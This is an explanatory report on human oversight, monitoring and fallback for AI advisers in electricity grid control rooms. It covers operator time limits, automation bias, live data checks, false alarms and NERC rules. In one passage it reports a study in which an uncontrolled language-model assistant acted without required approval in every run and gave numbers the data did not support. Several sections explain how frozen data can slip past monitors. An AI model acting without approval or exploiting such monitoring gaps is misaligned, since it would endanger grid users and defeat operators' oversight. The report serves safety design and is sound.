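Most AI tools in control rooms only make recommendations, so a wrong one does no harm unless an operator accepts it. Human review protects the grid only if the operator has time to check the recommendation and a way to tell that it is wrong.

### How much time each decision allows

The time for checking is whatever the other steps leave over:

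time to check = time until harm − age of the data − computing time − time to carry out the action

Control rooms receive new readings every 4 to 10 seconds and typically complete a state estimate within 60 seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from a US national laboratory. The estimate an operator sees can therefore be a minute old. Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes, the data are one minute old, the AI takes one minute to make a recommendation, and the power plants need eight minutes to change their output. The operator then has 15 − 1 − 1 − 8 = 5 minutes to decide. If the line can carry the overload for only ten minutes, the operator has no time to decide.

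| Decision | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the next day's power plants and line switching | Hours | Check and approve each plan |
| Relieve an overload that a line can briefly tolerate | Minutes | Approve one action, ideally from options prepared earlier |
| Send dispatch targets every five minutes | A few minutes at most, for many plants at once | Supervise, and block unusual orders |
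| Correct small imbalances through automatic generation control | Seconds | Supervise, and take over by hand if it goes wrong |
| Disconnect equipment or customers by relay | Often less than a second | Set the rules in advance and review them afterwards |

Operators lose the ability to approve every action long before the last row of the table. If ERCOT's dispatch program changed the targets of only a tenth of its roughly 1,250 generating units in a five-minute run, an operator would have 2.4 seconds for each. Operators can still watch the total across all units and stop a run that cuts 2,500 MW at once. Even that would have been too slow in the Iberian blackout, where the decisive losses took 78 seconds, about as long as one update of the readings and the state estimate.

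### Four conditions for effective oversight

Operators need enough time to catch a wrong recommendation, but they may have hours and still miss the error. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. It requires the person overseeing the AI system to have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions, which means being motivated to do the job properly.

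The city in the earlier example uses 200 MW and draws cheap power from a remote plant over two lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. The plant is producing 100 MW when one line trips. The substation's data link froze a moment earlier, so the control room's screen still shows 50 MW on each line. The AI adviser recommends raising the plant's output to 150 MW and predicts 75 MW on each line, but the remaining line would carry all 150 MW.

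The operator can change the outcome if rejecting the recommendation stops it and the local plant can supply the city instead. Having a reject button is not enough, since such a button may only partly work, as the "abort" button in California did in 2016.

Fatigue can prevent operators from controlling what they do. An operator at the end of a night shift may intend to check every recommendation but be unable to concentrate on any of them.

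Operators' intentions depend partly on what the company rewards. Rejecting this recommendation costs €2,000 an hour in more expensive power. If managers ask operators to justify rejecting advice but never accepting it, operators will learn to accept it. Tedious checking also reduces motivation. In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. This evidence comes from university grading, so it is a weak guide to how often grid operators would miss an error, but an operator who must approve hundreds of routine actions has a similar task.

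In the example, the operator does not meet the knowledge condition. Even a rested and motivated operator with full authority would see two lightly loaded lines on the screen and approve the 150 MW. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot do so. A company is under that illusion if it counts this operator's approval as a safeguard.

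### Why approval is not an independent check

A second check reduces risk most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose 20 of an AI adviser's recommendations are wrong, ten because of its own mistakes and ten because its data are false. The operator catches nine of the AI's own mistakes but none of the errors caused by false data, because the operator's displays use the same data. Eleven wrong recommendations get through. If the company had tested the operator only on the AI's own mistakes, it would have measured a 90% success rate and expected two to get through.

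Careful checking does not help an operator catch a data error if every check relies on the same data. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh et al., 2025) breaks down how TenneT's operators use the GridOptions tool into 20 steps. The operator chooses a data source in the fourth step, and every view in the remaining 16, which cover the overloaded lines, alternative strategies and switching actions, draws on that source. If the data shows a switch position incorrectly, an operator can complete all 16 steps conscientiously without seeing anything that contradicts it.

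GridOptions shows operators several strategies instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that giving evidence for and against a range of options makes better use of operators' expertise and makes them less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little. This is a good reason to prefer such a design when the data are right, but any error in the data affects all the options the operator chooses from.

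Leyli-abadi and colleagues also want GridOptions to measure its own uncertainty. That would help operators when a forecast is doubtful, but it would help less with the frozen link, because the readings would look normal and give the model no basis for reporting low confidence.

An independent check needs information that reaches the operator by another route. The operator could phone staff at the substation, or ask the neighbouring control room for its meter reading at the far end of the line. In 2003, it took a call to PJM to establish that the line in MISO's model was out of service. Such calls take minutes, so operators can't make one for every recommendation. A sensible rule would require a call when acting on one false reading would have serious consequences, as here.

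NERC's advice to display the values from all data sources side by side came from incidents with conventional software, but it also suits an AI adviser. The display could show the age of each line reading beside the recommendation to raise the plant's output to 150 MW, and mark both readings as coming from one substation. An operator who saw that neither reading had changed for ten minutes would have a reason to make the call.

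### Automation bias, alarms and fading skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The habit is hard to train away because it is reasonable from day to day. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator handles ten per shift, the operator will meet a wrong one about once in 100 shifts, and checking the rest will find no errors.

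Much of the research on this comes from aviation, nuclear power and industrial plants, as Gaube and colleagues note, and its results may not carry over exactly to grid control rooms, where operators work in teams and have anywhere from plenty of time to almost none to make a decision. But the same mechanism appeared on a grid with ordinary software in the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

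Too many alarms can be as bad as none. Choi and colleagues estimate that a transmission operator in Texas normally faces about 1,000 alarms a day, or one every minute and a half, but could have received more than 100,000 a day, or more than one every second, during the winter storm of February 2021. Utilities have asked software vendors to solve this problem for over a decade, with little progress. Operators also have an average of eight monitors each, in addition to the large wall displays.

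Choi and colleagues propose that AI should connect alarms with their likely cause and display only the information relevant to the problem. This could save an operator minutes in a storm, but it also lets the AI control what the operator can notice. If the AI identifies the wrong cause, the display may omit the reading that would have exposed the mistake. Operators should be able to open the raw alarms and measurements with one action, and should practise doing so.

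An operator who mostly watches software can lose situational awareness, the understanding of what is happening on the grid, why, and what is likely to come next. Gaube and colleagues treat this awareness as a condition for a safe handover, in which a person takes over from a system that has failed or reached its limits. An operator who has been adjusting power plants all morning already knows which ones respond slowly and which lines are nearly full, while one who has been watching the software has to work this out as the frequency is falling.

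Operators' skill fades more slowly, and a company may not notice. Swissgrid's staff had activated control energy by hand for decades before the autopilot took over in 2025, so they can recognize a sensible choice. People who join the control room in 2030 will not have that experience unless Swissgrid gives it to them. Regular shifts or simulator sessions without the AI would preserve the skill but reduce efficiency somewhat.

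### What tests with grid operators have measured

Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator had a separate session with the researchers in TenneT's control room, doing 11 small tasks and answering questions about trust. Four completed everything without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. The researchers then recorded three operators doing some broader tasks freely, and those three rated the workload and ease of use.

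| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust and acceptance | 8 | 69.2 |
| Ease of use | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 3 | 0 |

These are good results for a usable tool, and few studies can include every user. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the researchers picked two of the three operators for doing especially well in the first part, and nobody was handling an emergency at the same time. The operators were also fairly neutral about relying on AI, so they may have been more careful than colleagues who have used such a tool for years.

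Viebahn and colleagues point out that the test did not include a case in which the AI gave poor advice. It therefore measured whether operators can follow the tool, but not whether they can recognize advice they should not follow. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows the exact switching actions because they already knew them. This saves time on a normal day, but if the substation's layout had changed, operators who skipped the drawing might not have noticed.

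The test was part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and methods for assessing operators' trust and workload. It had also built software that simulates failures and cyberattacks during a test, which a study of wrong recommendations needs. AI4REALNET (2026) describes AINETUS, a platform that combines a simulated grid, reinforcement learning agents, an alarm function and a display for operators. The platform is now open source, as Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports, so other companies can run such tests with their own staff.

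Two experiments from outside the grid sector suggest how to test whether operators catch wrong recommendations. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people decided whether to carry out or abort a planned trajectory. In one version, the AI adviser was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather, so the researchers could examine whether participants noticed the errors and worked out when to expect them. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and gave AI suggestions to only one of two groups.

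An experiment with grid operators could freeze one substation's data in half of the sessions and compare operators who have an AI adviser with operators who do not. It should record how many wrong recommendations operators catch, how long they take to do so, and how many good recommendations they reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. The AI's errors should be rare, because an AI that is wrong 40% of the time would be too easy to distrust.

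### Language-model assistants in the control room

Several groups are building assistants that let operators ask questions in ordinary language. eGridGPT, from the US laboratory where Choi works, would write and run code to fetch data, start an analysis and pass the results to the next program. If a stability analysis predicted cascading failures, for instance, it could run further calculations to find a different dispatch. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, would test the proposals before an operator decided. But the twin starts from a snapshot of live measurements and the network model, so in the example of the frozen link it would also show two working lines.

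Choi and colleagues suggest certifying AI assistants, as NERC certifies human operators. An assistant might have to pass the operators' exam and separate tests in tasks such as contingency analysis. The exam would usefully show that the assistant knows the rules, but a candidate can answer every question correctly and still be unable to tell that a meter is stuck on an old reading.

GAIA instead trains the language model itself for dispatch tasks and, according to *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026), does not call external grid software. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a project that connects language models to a power-system simulator so that they can carry out studies for transmission operators. The project is a first step, and its requirements include traceable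 results and human oversight.

The most thorough test is of a prototype that Mylonas and colleagues built for the Greek transmission grid. The language model can only choose an analysis tool and fill in its settings. A separate control layer then enforces four rules:

- Only tools on an approved list can run.
- The model has a limited number of steps per request.
- Actions with effects outside the conversation need an operator's approval.
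- Every number in an answer must come from the grid software, with its unit, variable and time.

The researchers wrote 118 tasks, including requests with missing data, failed services and attempts to trick the model. In 590 runs with their main model, the small Mistral-Nemo, the assistant completed 93.7% of tasks and never broke any of the four rules. It also never broke them in 1,416 runs with four other models. The table compares the prototype with a version that used the same model without the control layer.

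| Result | With the control layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that acted without the required approval | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Answers whose numbers all had support in the data | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 |
| Ordinary analysis tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% |

The control layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, so speed is not a reason to leave it out. Al-Refai and colleagues found that weak human oversight of AI agents is a recurring gap in power systems and three other fields. Enforced approval is a practical way to close part of that gap.

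These results do not show whether people would catch the remaining mistakes, because a script played the operator and approved the proposals. In three runs, the assistant proposed simulating the failure of one line when the task required two. These runs still satisfied the approval rule, which checks whether an action was approved, not whether it was right. The actions that needed approval were also mild, such as running a simulation or a forecast, and none of them switched a real line.

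In 11 of 310 ordinary analysis runs, the assistant chose the wrong tool or settings. It sometimes returned solar figures for a question about wind, or a generation forecast for a question about demand. Every number was real and correctly labeled, so Mylonas and colleagues argue that an operator could see the mistake. But an operator in a hurry might read only the number. The researchers plan to test this in a simulated control room, comparing people who use the assistant with those who have only the usual displays.

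The prototype never turns a missing measurement into zero, and if fewer than half of the expected readings are there, it reports the gap instead of answering. But a meter that kept sending the same plausible value with new timestamps would probably pass these checks. The operator would then receive a false number with a correct source, unit and time.

### The case for more closed-loop control

If operators cannot reliably catch wrong recommendations, one response is to stop relying on them to do so. ERCOT points out that operators must respond quickly when demand or generation changes, and expects machine learning to help them decide faster. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) adds that the energy transition is changing generation, demand and the grid's own devices at the same time. These changes give operators more work without adding more operators or increasing how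 much each can attend to. If an overloaded line must be relieved within five minutes, an approval that takes three leaves only two minutes to act.

People also introduce errors, as the MISO analyst did in 2003 by leaving the state estimator's automatic runs off. Gaube and colleagues count harm from human intervention among the risks that good oversight should reduce. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the operator caught nine of the 20 wrong ones. If the same operator also rejected 30 good ones and chose something worse each time, there would be 41 mistakes instead of 20, and the grid would seem better off without the operator.

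That count weights all mistakes equally. In the two-line example, wrongly rejecting the cheap dispatch only wastes money, but wrongly accepting it may cut the city's supply. An operator can therefore be worth having even if they make several wrong rejections for each wrong acceptance they prevent.

Faster decisions are a reason to automate only where delay does harm. TenneT plans its switching a day ahead, so removing the operator would bring little benefit and would lose someone who can phone a substation to check the data. When a decision must be made within seconds, software has to act, but it will act on the same false data and can send the resulting instructions to hundreds of plants before anyone objects.

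Closed-loop control is therefore best suited to small, frequent actions that are easy to reverse, such as Swissgrid's choice among offers of control energy. People still oversee these actions, but afterwards. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which staff study many outputs together and then retrain or redesign the system. An engineer can compare a month of automatic actions with corrected meter data and find a reading that had been frozen for an hour, which an operator with 2.4 seconds per order could not have noticed.

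## How can a utility monitor an AI system, limit it and fall back without it?

Operators will miss some wrong recommendations, so a utility has to look for an AI system's faults before giving it authority, and limit the harm from the faults it does not find. Suppose a utility is considering an AI adviser that recommends new output targets for a region's power plants every five minutes to keep power lines within their limits. The utility can first test the adviser on old records and then on live data, next show its recommendations to operators, and perhaps finally let it take a few actions without approval.

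### Replay on past data

In a replay, engineers run the adviser on a year or two of old records as if the readings were arriving live. The records must hold the readings as they first arrived, including the late and wrong ones. If staff have since corrected the archive, the adviser gets better data in the test than the control room had at the time.

The engineers then damage the records on purpose. They still have the original readings, so they can calculate how each recommendation would have affected the real grid.

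| Damage to the record | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|
| Delete one line's readings for three hours | Give similar advice with a larger safety margin |
| Freeze every reading from one substation | Stop recommending actions that depend on it |
| Report an open line as closed | Point out that the meter on the line reads zero |
| Cut off a whole region during a storm | Give no advice and alert the operator |

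In the earlier example, where one of a city's two lines is out of service, an adviser that fails the third test would recommend sending 150 MW over the remaining line. That error would barely change an average score over a year, so the utility should count dangerous recommendations separately.

TenneT uses a form of replay to prepare its GridOptions tool. Viebahn and colleagues run the slow search for switching plans on many past days and compare the results with plans operators already know. They warn that day-ahead data usually contain errors, and suggest also testing the plans afterwards on snapshots of the grid's actual condition.

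Replay cannot show how the grid would have responded if operators had followed the adviser, because the recorded flows came from what operators did at the time. Engineers have to simulate the difference. Old records also contain few emergencies. Engineers can add more, but only the ones they think of, and they might not think of power plants disconnecting too early, as some did in Spain.

### Shadow mode and the Australian example

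Shadow mode shows whether the adviser works with live data links, late readings and a deadline every five minutes. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which also operates the power system in most of the country, has a well-documented version of this stage. Australian wind and solar farms can supply their own forecasts of their output five minutes ahead, and AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) sets out how such a forecast comes to be used in dispatch. The rules apply to any forecasting model, whether or not it uses AI.

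AEMO first collects a farm's forecasts for at least eight weeks without using them. It then applies three tests:

- In at least 95% of the five-minute periods, a forecast arrived ten seconds or more before the period began.
- At least 60% of the periods allow a fair comparison. A period in which the grid forced the farm to cut its output usually does not count, unless the farm also reported what it could have produced.
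- The farm's forecast is at least as accurate as AEMO's own, by both the average error and the root-mean-square error.

If a forecast fails AEMO's test, AEMO keeps it out of dispatch and tests it again a week later. For solar farms, the test excludes night hours, because any model can correctly forecast zero output then.

The two error measures are sensitive to different faults. A forecast that is always 2 MW off has an average error and a root-mean-square error of 2 MW. One that is right nine times and 15 MW off the tenth time has a lower average error, 1.5 MW, but a higher root-mean-square error, 4.7 MW. A grid can usually absorb many small errors more easily than one large one.

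The weak point is the measurement of actual output, which AEMO takes from a farm's telemetry. If the meter freezes but its readings still look valid, a forecast that repeats the frozen value will score perfectly. If the telemetry is marked as bad, AEMO uses the farm's previous dispatch target instead, so it compares the forecast with what the farm was told to produce rather than what it produced. A utility testing an adviser should check a sample of results against a separate source, such as its billing meters.

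Eight weeks of five-minute runs sounds like a lot of evidence, but it says little about rare errors. If *n* independent runs contain no dangerous recommendation, the utility can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 / n

Eight weeks give 16,128 runs, so the limit is about one dangerous recommendation in 5,400 runs. At 288 runs a day, that still allows one every 19 days. Showing that dangerous recommendations occur less than once a year would take about three years without any. In practice it would take longer, because runs five minutes apart share the same weather and broken sensors, so they are not independent.

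Shadow mode also misses faults that appear only when the grid responds to the AI. For example, an agent that keeps moving power away from a line with a frozen meter would look harmless, because nobody carries out its orders.

### Advisory mode and the case for closed-loop control

While the AI system runs in advisory mode, the utility learns whether operators understand its recommendations, how long they take to decide, and why they reject some. The utility should record those reasons, because they often involve something missing from the system's data, such as a repair crew working near a line.

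The acceptance rate alone is poor evidence for moving the AI system beyond an advisory role. If operators accept 98% of its recommendations, the recommendations may be very good or the operators may have stopped checking them. Operators also reject some of the worst advice before it affects the grid, so a good record at this stage depends on both the system and the operators and does not show how the system would perform alone.

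No realistic trial can prove that an adviser is safe in rare emergencies, so a utility should justify closed-loop control mainly by limiting the harm the adviser can do. Suppose the utility lets the adviser move up to 20 MW at a time without approval, and no more than 60 MW in total before an operator reviews its actions. If every line the adviser affects has at least 60 MW to spare after the worst single failure, and the utility holds more than 60 MW of reserve, the adviser cannot overload a line or cause a shortage even if every action is wrong. The utility calculates spare capacity from measurements, so it should leave an extra margin for measurement errors.

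The actions should also be quick to reverse. Viebahn and colleagues mark the switches that staff cannot operate remotely. An action is a poor candidate for automation if someone has to drive to a substation to undo it.

Approval of an AI system should be temporary. Every week, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) compares each wind or solar farm's forecast with AEMO's own over the last one, four and eight weeks. It stops using the farm's forecast in dispatch if that forecast does worse over all three periods, so one good week is enough to keep it in use. That is reasonable for a forecast of one farm's output five minutes ahead, but an AI system that controls many plants should have to pass the test for all three periods.

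Updates complicate this monitoring. AEMO gives each forecasting model an identification number and expects farms to test a new model before submitting it, but it bases approval on the farm's overall forecast, so a new model can apparently enter dispatch on the old one's record. The standard of comparison can also change. WattClarity's *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance* describes how AEMO replaced its own forecasting system in November 2022 and paused removals to give farms time to adapt. A utility should repeat replay and a period in shadow mode for each new version of its adviser, even if the change looks small.

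### Live checks, from the inputs to the action

Once the adviser is in use, software should check each recommendation before an operator sees it or a plant receives it. It should run the quickest checks first, because calculating power flows from hour-old readings is pointless.

**The program checks the age and plausibility of the inputs.** It compares each reading's timestamp with the clock and rejects impossible values, such as output above a wind farm's capacity. It also looks for readings that never change. The flow on a busy line normally varies a little from one scan to the next, so ten identical values in a row suggest a frozen meter, even if their timestamps are new. Repeated zeros are expected from a plant that is switched off.

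If an essential input is missing, the safest response may be to give no answer. AEMO's *Identification of Affected Dispatch Intervals* (2023), a draft procedure for Western Australia, describes how staff screen the data before each run of the dispatch program and, where they can, replace bad values with data from other sources. If a required input has no substitute, AEMO does not run the program for that period.

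AEMO now accepts farms' forecasts until ten seconds before each period, instead of 70. Forecasts can therefore use newer readings, but the software has less time to find a bad one.

**Agreement between sources.** The program compares the meter readings from the two ends of a line, the power entering each substation with the power leaving it, and each switch's reported position with the flow measured beside it. Two readings that pass through the same substation computer should count as one source, because a single fault can freeze both.

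**Signs of unfamiliar conditions.** Inputs can be correct and still differ from anything in the adviser's training data. Checking each input against its past range is not enough, because the combination may be new. For two quantities, a common measure of how unusual a combination is, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here z₁ and z₂ show how many standard deviations each quantity is from its average, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose z₁ is demand, z₂ is temperature, and ρ is 0.9 because air conditioning raises demand on hot days. If both are two standard deviations above average, d is about 2, which is normal for a hot day. If demand is equally high but the temperature is two standard deviations below average, d is about 9, which means that either the adviser's data include no such day or one of the readings is wrong.

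ERCOT lists a related tool among its possible uses of machine learning. It would recognise weather patterns that tend to make net load forecasts wrong and warn operators of the risk. A forecast's prediction interval can also serve as a warning if it widens when inputs are missing.

**An independent power-flow check** uses a separate program to calculate the flows that would follow the recommended action, including after any single failure. TenneT runs this check with the simulator its staff use for daily operation. This protects against mistakes in the search software, but the simulator uses the same grid model and power forecasts as that software, so it would repeat any error in them, as would a safety layer inside a dispatch model. Some of the check's data should therefore come from a separate source.

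NESO found that topology optimisation software is still too slow for use within the day when it solves the full AC equations, and that the simpler DC calculation is good enough for overloaded lines. Checking one action takes far less computing than searching through thousands, so a utility may be able to solve the full equations for that check. It should do so if it can, because the DC calculation would miss a voltage problem like the one in Spain.

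**Limits on the size and speed of actions.** The last check, which needs no grid model, caps the change in one action, the total change in an hour and the number of plants involved. The utility can also restrict the kinds of action available. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, by two researchers at the French system operator RTE, proposes that an assistant's tools depend on the user's role. For example, someone in grid operation would not get the planners' tools for changing the structure of the network model.

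### What each warning should trigger

A warning is more useful if everyone knows in advance what action it triggers. The table is an example for the hypothetical adviser. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a utility would have to set its own from replay tests.

| Warning | Illustrative threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A minor reading is late | 1 minute old | Use an estimate and hold 20 MW more reserve |
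| A reading from a critical line is late or frozen | 2 minutes without a change | Block actions that affect the line, and phone the substation |
| Two sources disagree | More than 5% of the line's limit | Plan for the more dangerous value until staff find the error |
| Conditions are unfamiliar | Further from average than 99% of the training data | Switch from closed-loop to advisory mode and hold 200 MW more reserve |
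| The power-flow check predicts an overload | Any line above 100% of its limit after a single failure | Block the action and show the operator both results |
| The checks keep blocking actions | Three in an hour | Turn the adviser off and use conventional dispatch |
| Telemetry fails across a region | More than 20% of readings missing | Operate manually and ask neighbouring control rooms for their readings |

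Software should be able to reduce the adviser's authority immediately, but only a person should be able to restore it. Otherwise a link that fails and recovers every few minutes would keep switching the adviser off and on.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one in 1,000 of the adviser's decisions is wrong, and a check catches 95% of the wrong decisions but also flags 2% of the sound ones. The table shows the results over 1,000 days, or 288,000 decisions.

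| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 274 | 14 | 288 |
| Sound decisions | 5,754 | 281,958 | 287,712 |
| All decisions | 6,028 | 281,972 | 288,000 |

Operators get about six alarms a day, and only one in 22 points to a wrong decision. The monitor flags 95% of wrong decisions and 2% of sound ones, but sound decisions are so much more common that they cause nearly all the alarms.

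If each of the six daily alarms takes ten minutes to investigate, together they take up an hour of an operator's day, on top of the control room's other alarms. An operator who finds nothing wrong 21 times out of 22 will be tempted to dismiss the next alarm. If operators dismiss half the alarms unread, the share of errors caught falls from 95% to 47.5%, and an error goes undetected about every seven days instead of every 69. The false alarms will probably also come in bursts during storms, which produce unusual readings and leave operators the least time to investigate.

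Australia's electricity market has for years used software to flag any dispatch run in which a wrong input may have distorted prices. According to AEMO's *Automated Procedures for Identifying Intervals Subject to Review* (2019), the flag triggers an automatic notice to the market, and AEMO then has up to 30 minutes to reject the prices. NEMMCO, which ran the market before AEMO, said a person makes that decision because automatic checks struggle to distinguish a wrong result from an unusual but correct one, while control-room staff can normally do so quickly and reliably.

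The rules once required the software to be right about most of the runs it flagged, but AEMC (2009), the commission that makes the market's rules, dropped that requirement. The calculation above suggests why it would be hard to meet when errors are rare. AEMO still tries to reduce false alarms. Its *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021) reviewed the flags from 2020 and covered new settings for the links between regions. A later review again found many false alarms, and in it AEMO proposed raising the trigger for the Terranora link from 80 to 100 MW.

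A higher trigger reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose it cuts the adviser's false flags from 2% to 0.5% of sound decisions, and the share of errors caught from 95% to 80%. Operators then get fewer than two alarms a day, and one in seven is real, but an error gets through every 17 days. Under the Australian procedure, staff can also correct a price half an hour later. That would be too late for the adviser, because the power plants would already have changed their output.

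A second, independent check offers a better trade-off. In the table, it is assumed to have the same error rates as the first check and to fail for unrelated reasons.

| When the alarm sounds | Alarms a day | Share that are real | A wrong decision gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 6.0 | 1 in 22 | Every 69 days |
| Both checks flag the decision | 0.4 | 2 in 3 | Every 36 days |
| Either check flags the decision | 11.7 | 1 in 41 | Every 3.8 years |

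The utility can combine the last two rows. If both checks flag a decision, the software blocks it and alerts the operator, who has good reason to take the alarm seriously. If only one does, which happens about 11 times a day, the software keeps the previous dispatch for five minutes and records the event without alerting the operator. This works as long as demand is not changing quickly and the previous dispatch is still safe.

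If two checks on an AI system's decisions rely on the same frozen reading, a wrong decision may still get through every 69 days. Combining a power-flow calculation with a cap on the size of actions is therefore better than using two power-flow programs that share a state estimate.

### An override that works

The operator on duty must be allowed to turn the adviser off without asking a manager or the supplier. Similarly, AEMO's control room staff can remove a farm's forecast without contacting the farm first if the forecast contains a gross error that could endanger the grid or distort the market. Dispatch then automatically uses AEMO's own forecast, and the farm's forecast stays out until it passes a weekly assessment.

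A utility should be able to stop everything that came from the adviser with one action. That includes orders waiting to go out and schedules that other programs have already built from its advice, like those behind the largest cut in California in 2016.

Turning the adviser off also leaves the grid in the state the last orders created, which may be dangerous. The utility therefore needs to work out a safe state in advance, such as 100 MW from each plant in the two-line example.

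A familiar arrangement can be unsafe. TenneT's operators prefer to keep the connections between the sections of each substation closed all day. On one day that Viebahn and colleagues show, this default would have left lines at risk for many hours of being overloaded after a single failure. The utility should therefore recalculate the safe state every day and whenever an important line goes out of service.

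The fallback must also work without the data that caused the adviser's error. AEMO's own forecasts combine several weather forecasts with telemetry from the farm. If the farm's meter freezes, it could cause errors in both the farm's forecast and the AEMO forecast that replaces it. If AEMO's forecast is missing too, the default can be the farm's latest measured output, which depends on the same meter. A forecast based on weather data and neighbouring farms would be less accurate on a normal day but would not depend on that meter. For the dispatch adviser, the fallback could be a conventional program with conservative line limits and, if that fails too, a printed list of plant outputs for each level of demand.

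Regular drills test whether these measures work under pressure. A drill should continue until the grid is back in balance, because turning off the software was not enough at Nevada Power. Some drills should begin with a screen that looks normal and a substation whose data have frozen, because an announced failure doesn't test whether operators notice the fault. The utility should measure the time from the start of the fault to a safe state. If that takes 20 minutes and a line can carry an overload for only 15, the utility should reduce the adviser's limits until its operators are faster.

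### Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed

After an incident, investigators need to know what data the AI system received, what it recommended and why. One expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct this, but the claim did not come from a survey.

Saving the recommendation is not enough. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce because it depends on the data, settings and policies as well as on models that can give different outputs for the same input. For each decision, the dispatch adviser's log should therefore contain:

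- every input as it arrived, with its time, source and quality mark, and any estimate that replaced it
- the topology and line limits in use
- the version of the model, its settings and any random numbers it used
- the recommendation, the alternatives and the result of each check
- the operator's decision and reason, the orders sent and the plants' response

Storage is cheap enough to keep the input data for every decision. If the adviser uses 5,000 readings of 16 bytes each, one decision needs 80 kilobytes, and a year of decisions needs about 8.4 gigabytes. Keeping old versions of the model and its software working is harder. Staff can test this every month by rerunning ten past decisions chosen at random. If a result differs, something is missing from the log.

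Language-model assistants need extra care because they choose which calculations to run. RTE's researchers have built a tool that can export a study as a Python script. An engineer can run the script to repeat the calculation without the language model and check the assistant's numbers. The script does not show why the model chose that calculation, so the utility should also log the operator's request and the model's plan.

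Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain an AI decision often does not hold the evidence for it. Piernot's examples come from hiring, lending and customer service, but a utility that rents its AI adviser as an online service could have the same problem. The supplier might replace the model overnight and keep no copy of the old one. The contract should require notice of every change and access to old versions for as long as an investigation might need them.

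## What do regulators require?

Regulators can control grid AI through reliability rules and AI rules. Reliability rules set what a system operator must do, such as check the grid every half hour, whatever software it uses. AI rules set how a company must build, test and supervise the AI. Most reliability rules are binding and predate the AI rules. The main binding AI rules for grids are the European Union's, which take effect in December 2027 and will probably cover only a small share of the tools in use.

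### North American reliability standards

NERC's reliability standards apply in the United States and most of Canada. In the United States they become enforceable once FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. The standards below apply to both AI and conventional software.

**Data quality.** TOP-010 covers companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand, and IRO-018 covers the reliability coordinators above them. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* contains the original text, and the current versions keep the same main duties. Each company needs a procedure that includes criteria for judging live data, a way to show operators how good the data are, and steps for resolving problems with whoever supplies them. NERC's *Technical Rationale* suggests criteria such as whether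 a value is outside a set range or has not updated within a set time.

Transmission companies and coordinators must also judge the quality of their analysis, such as the state estimator's results. A separate monitor has to alert operators if the alarm software fails. NERC referred to the 2003 blackout in its petition for these standards. In 2003, a working monitor would have alerted FirstEnergy's operators that their alarms had stalled.

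NERC's *TOP-010-1* does not set the age at which a reading counts as stale, so a company that waits 15 minutes before flagging a frozen meter can comply. In the version British Columbia adopted, a procedure that lacks one of the three required elements is a moderate violation. An auditor can therefore penalise a company more easily for a missing procedure than for a weak one.

TOP-001 requires transmission companies to ensure that someone assesses the grid at least every 30 minutes, using live data. The assessment covers present conditions and what would happen after a failure. *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a joint review by the regulator FERC and the ERO Enterprise (NERC and its regional bodies), quotes the definition, which includes line and generator outages, equipment ratings and the limits of protection systems. The definition also allows a company to use another organisation's assessment.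 A company whose state estimator fails for 37 minutes, as in the case NERC described in 2015, can therefore comply if its reliability coordinator's estimator still works.

The definition does not prescribe a method, so a learned state estimator could apparently contribute to the assessment. But the company would have to choose its quality criteria carefully. It can check whether a least-squares program found a solution, but a learned estimator would always pass that check.

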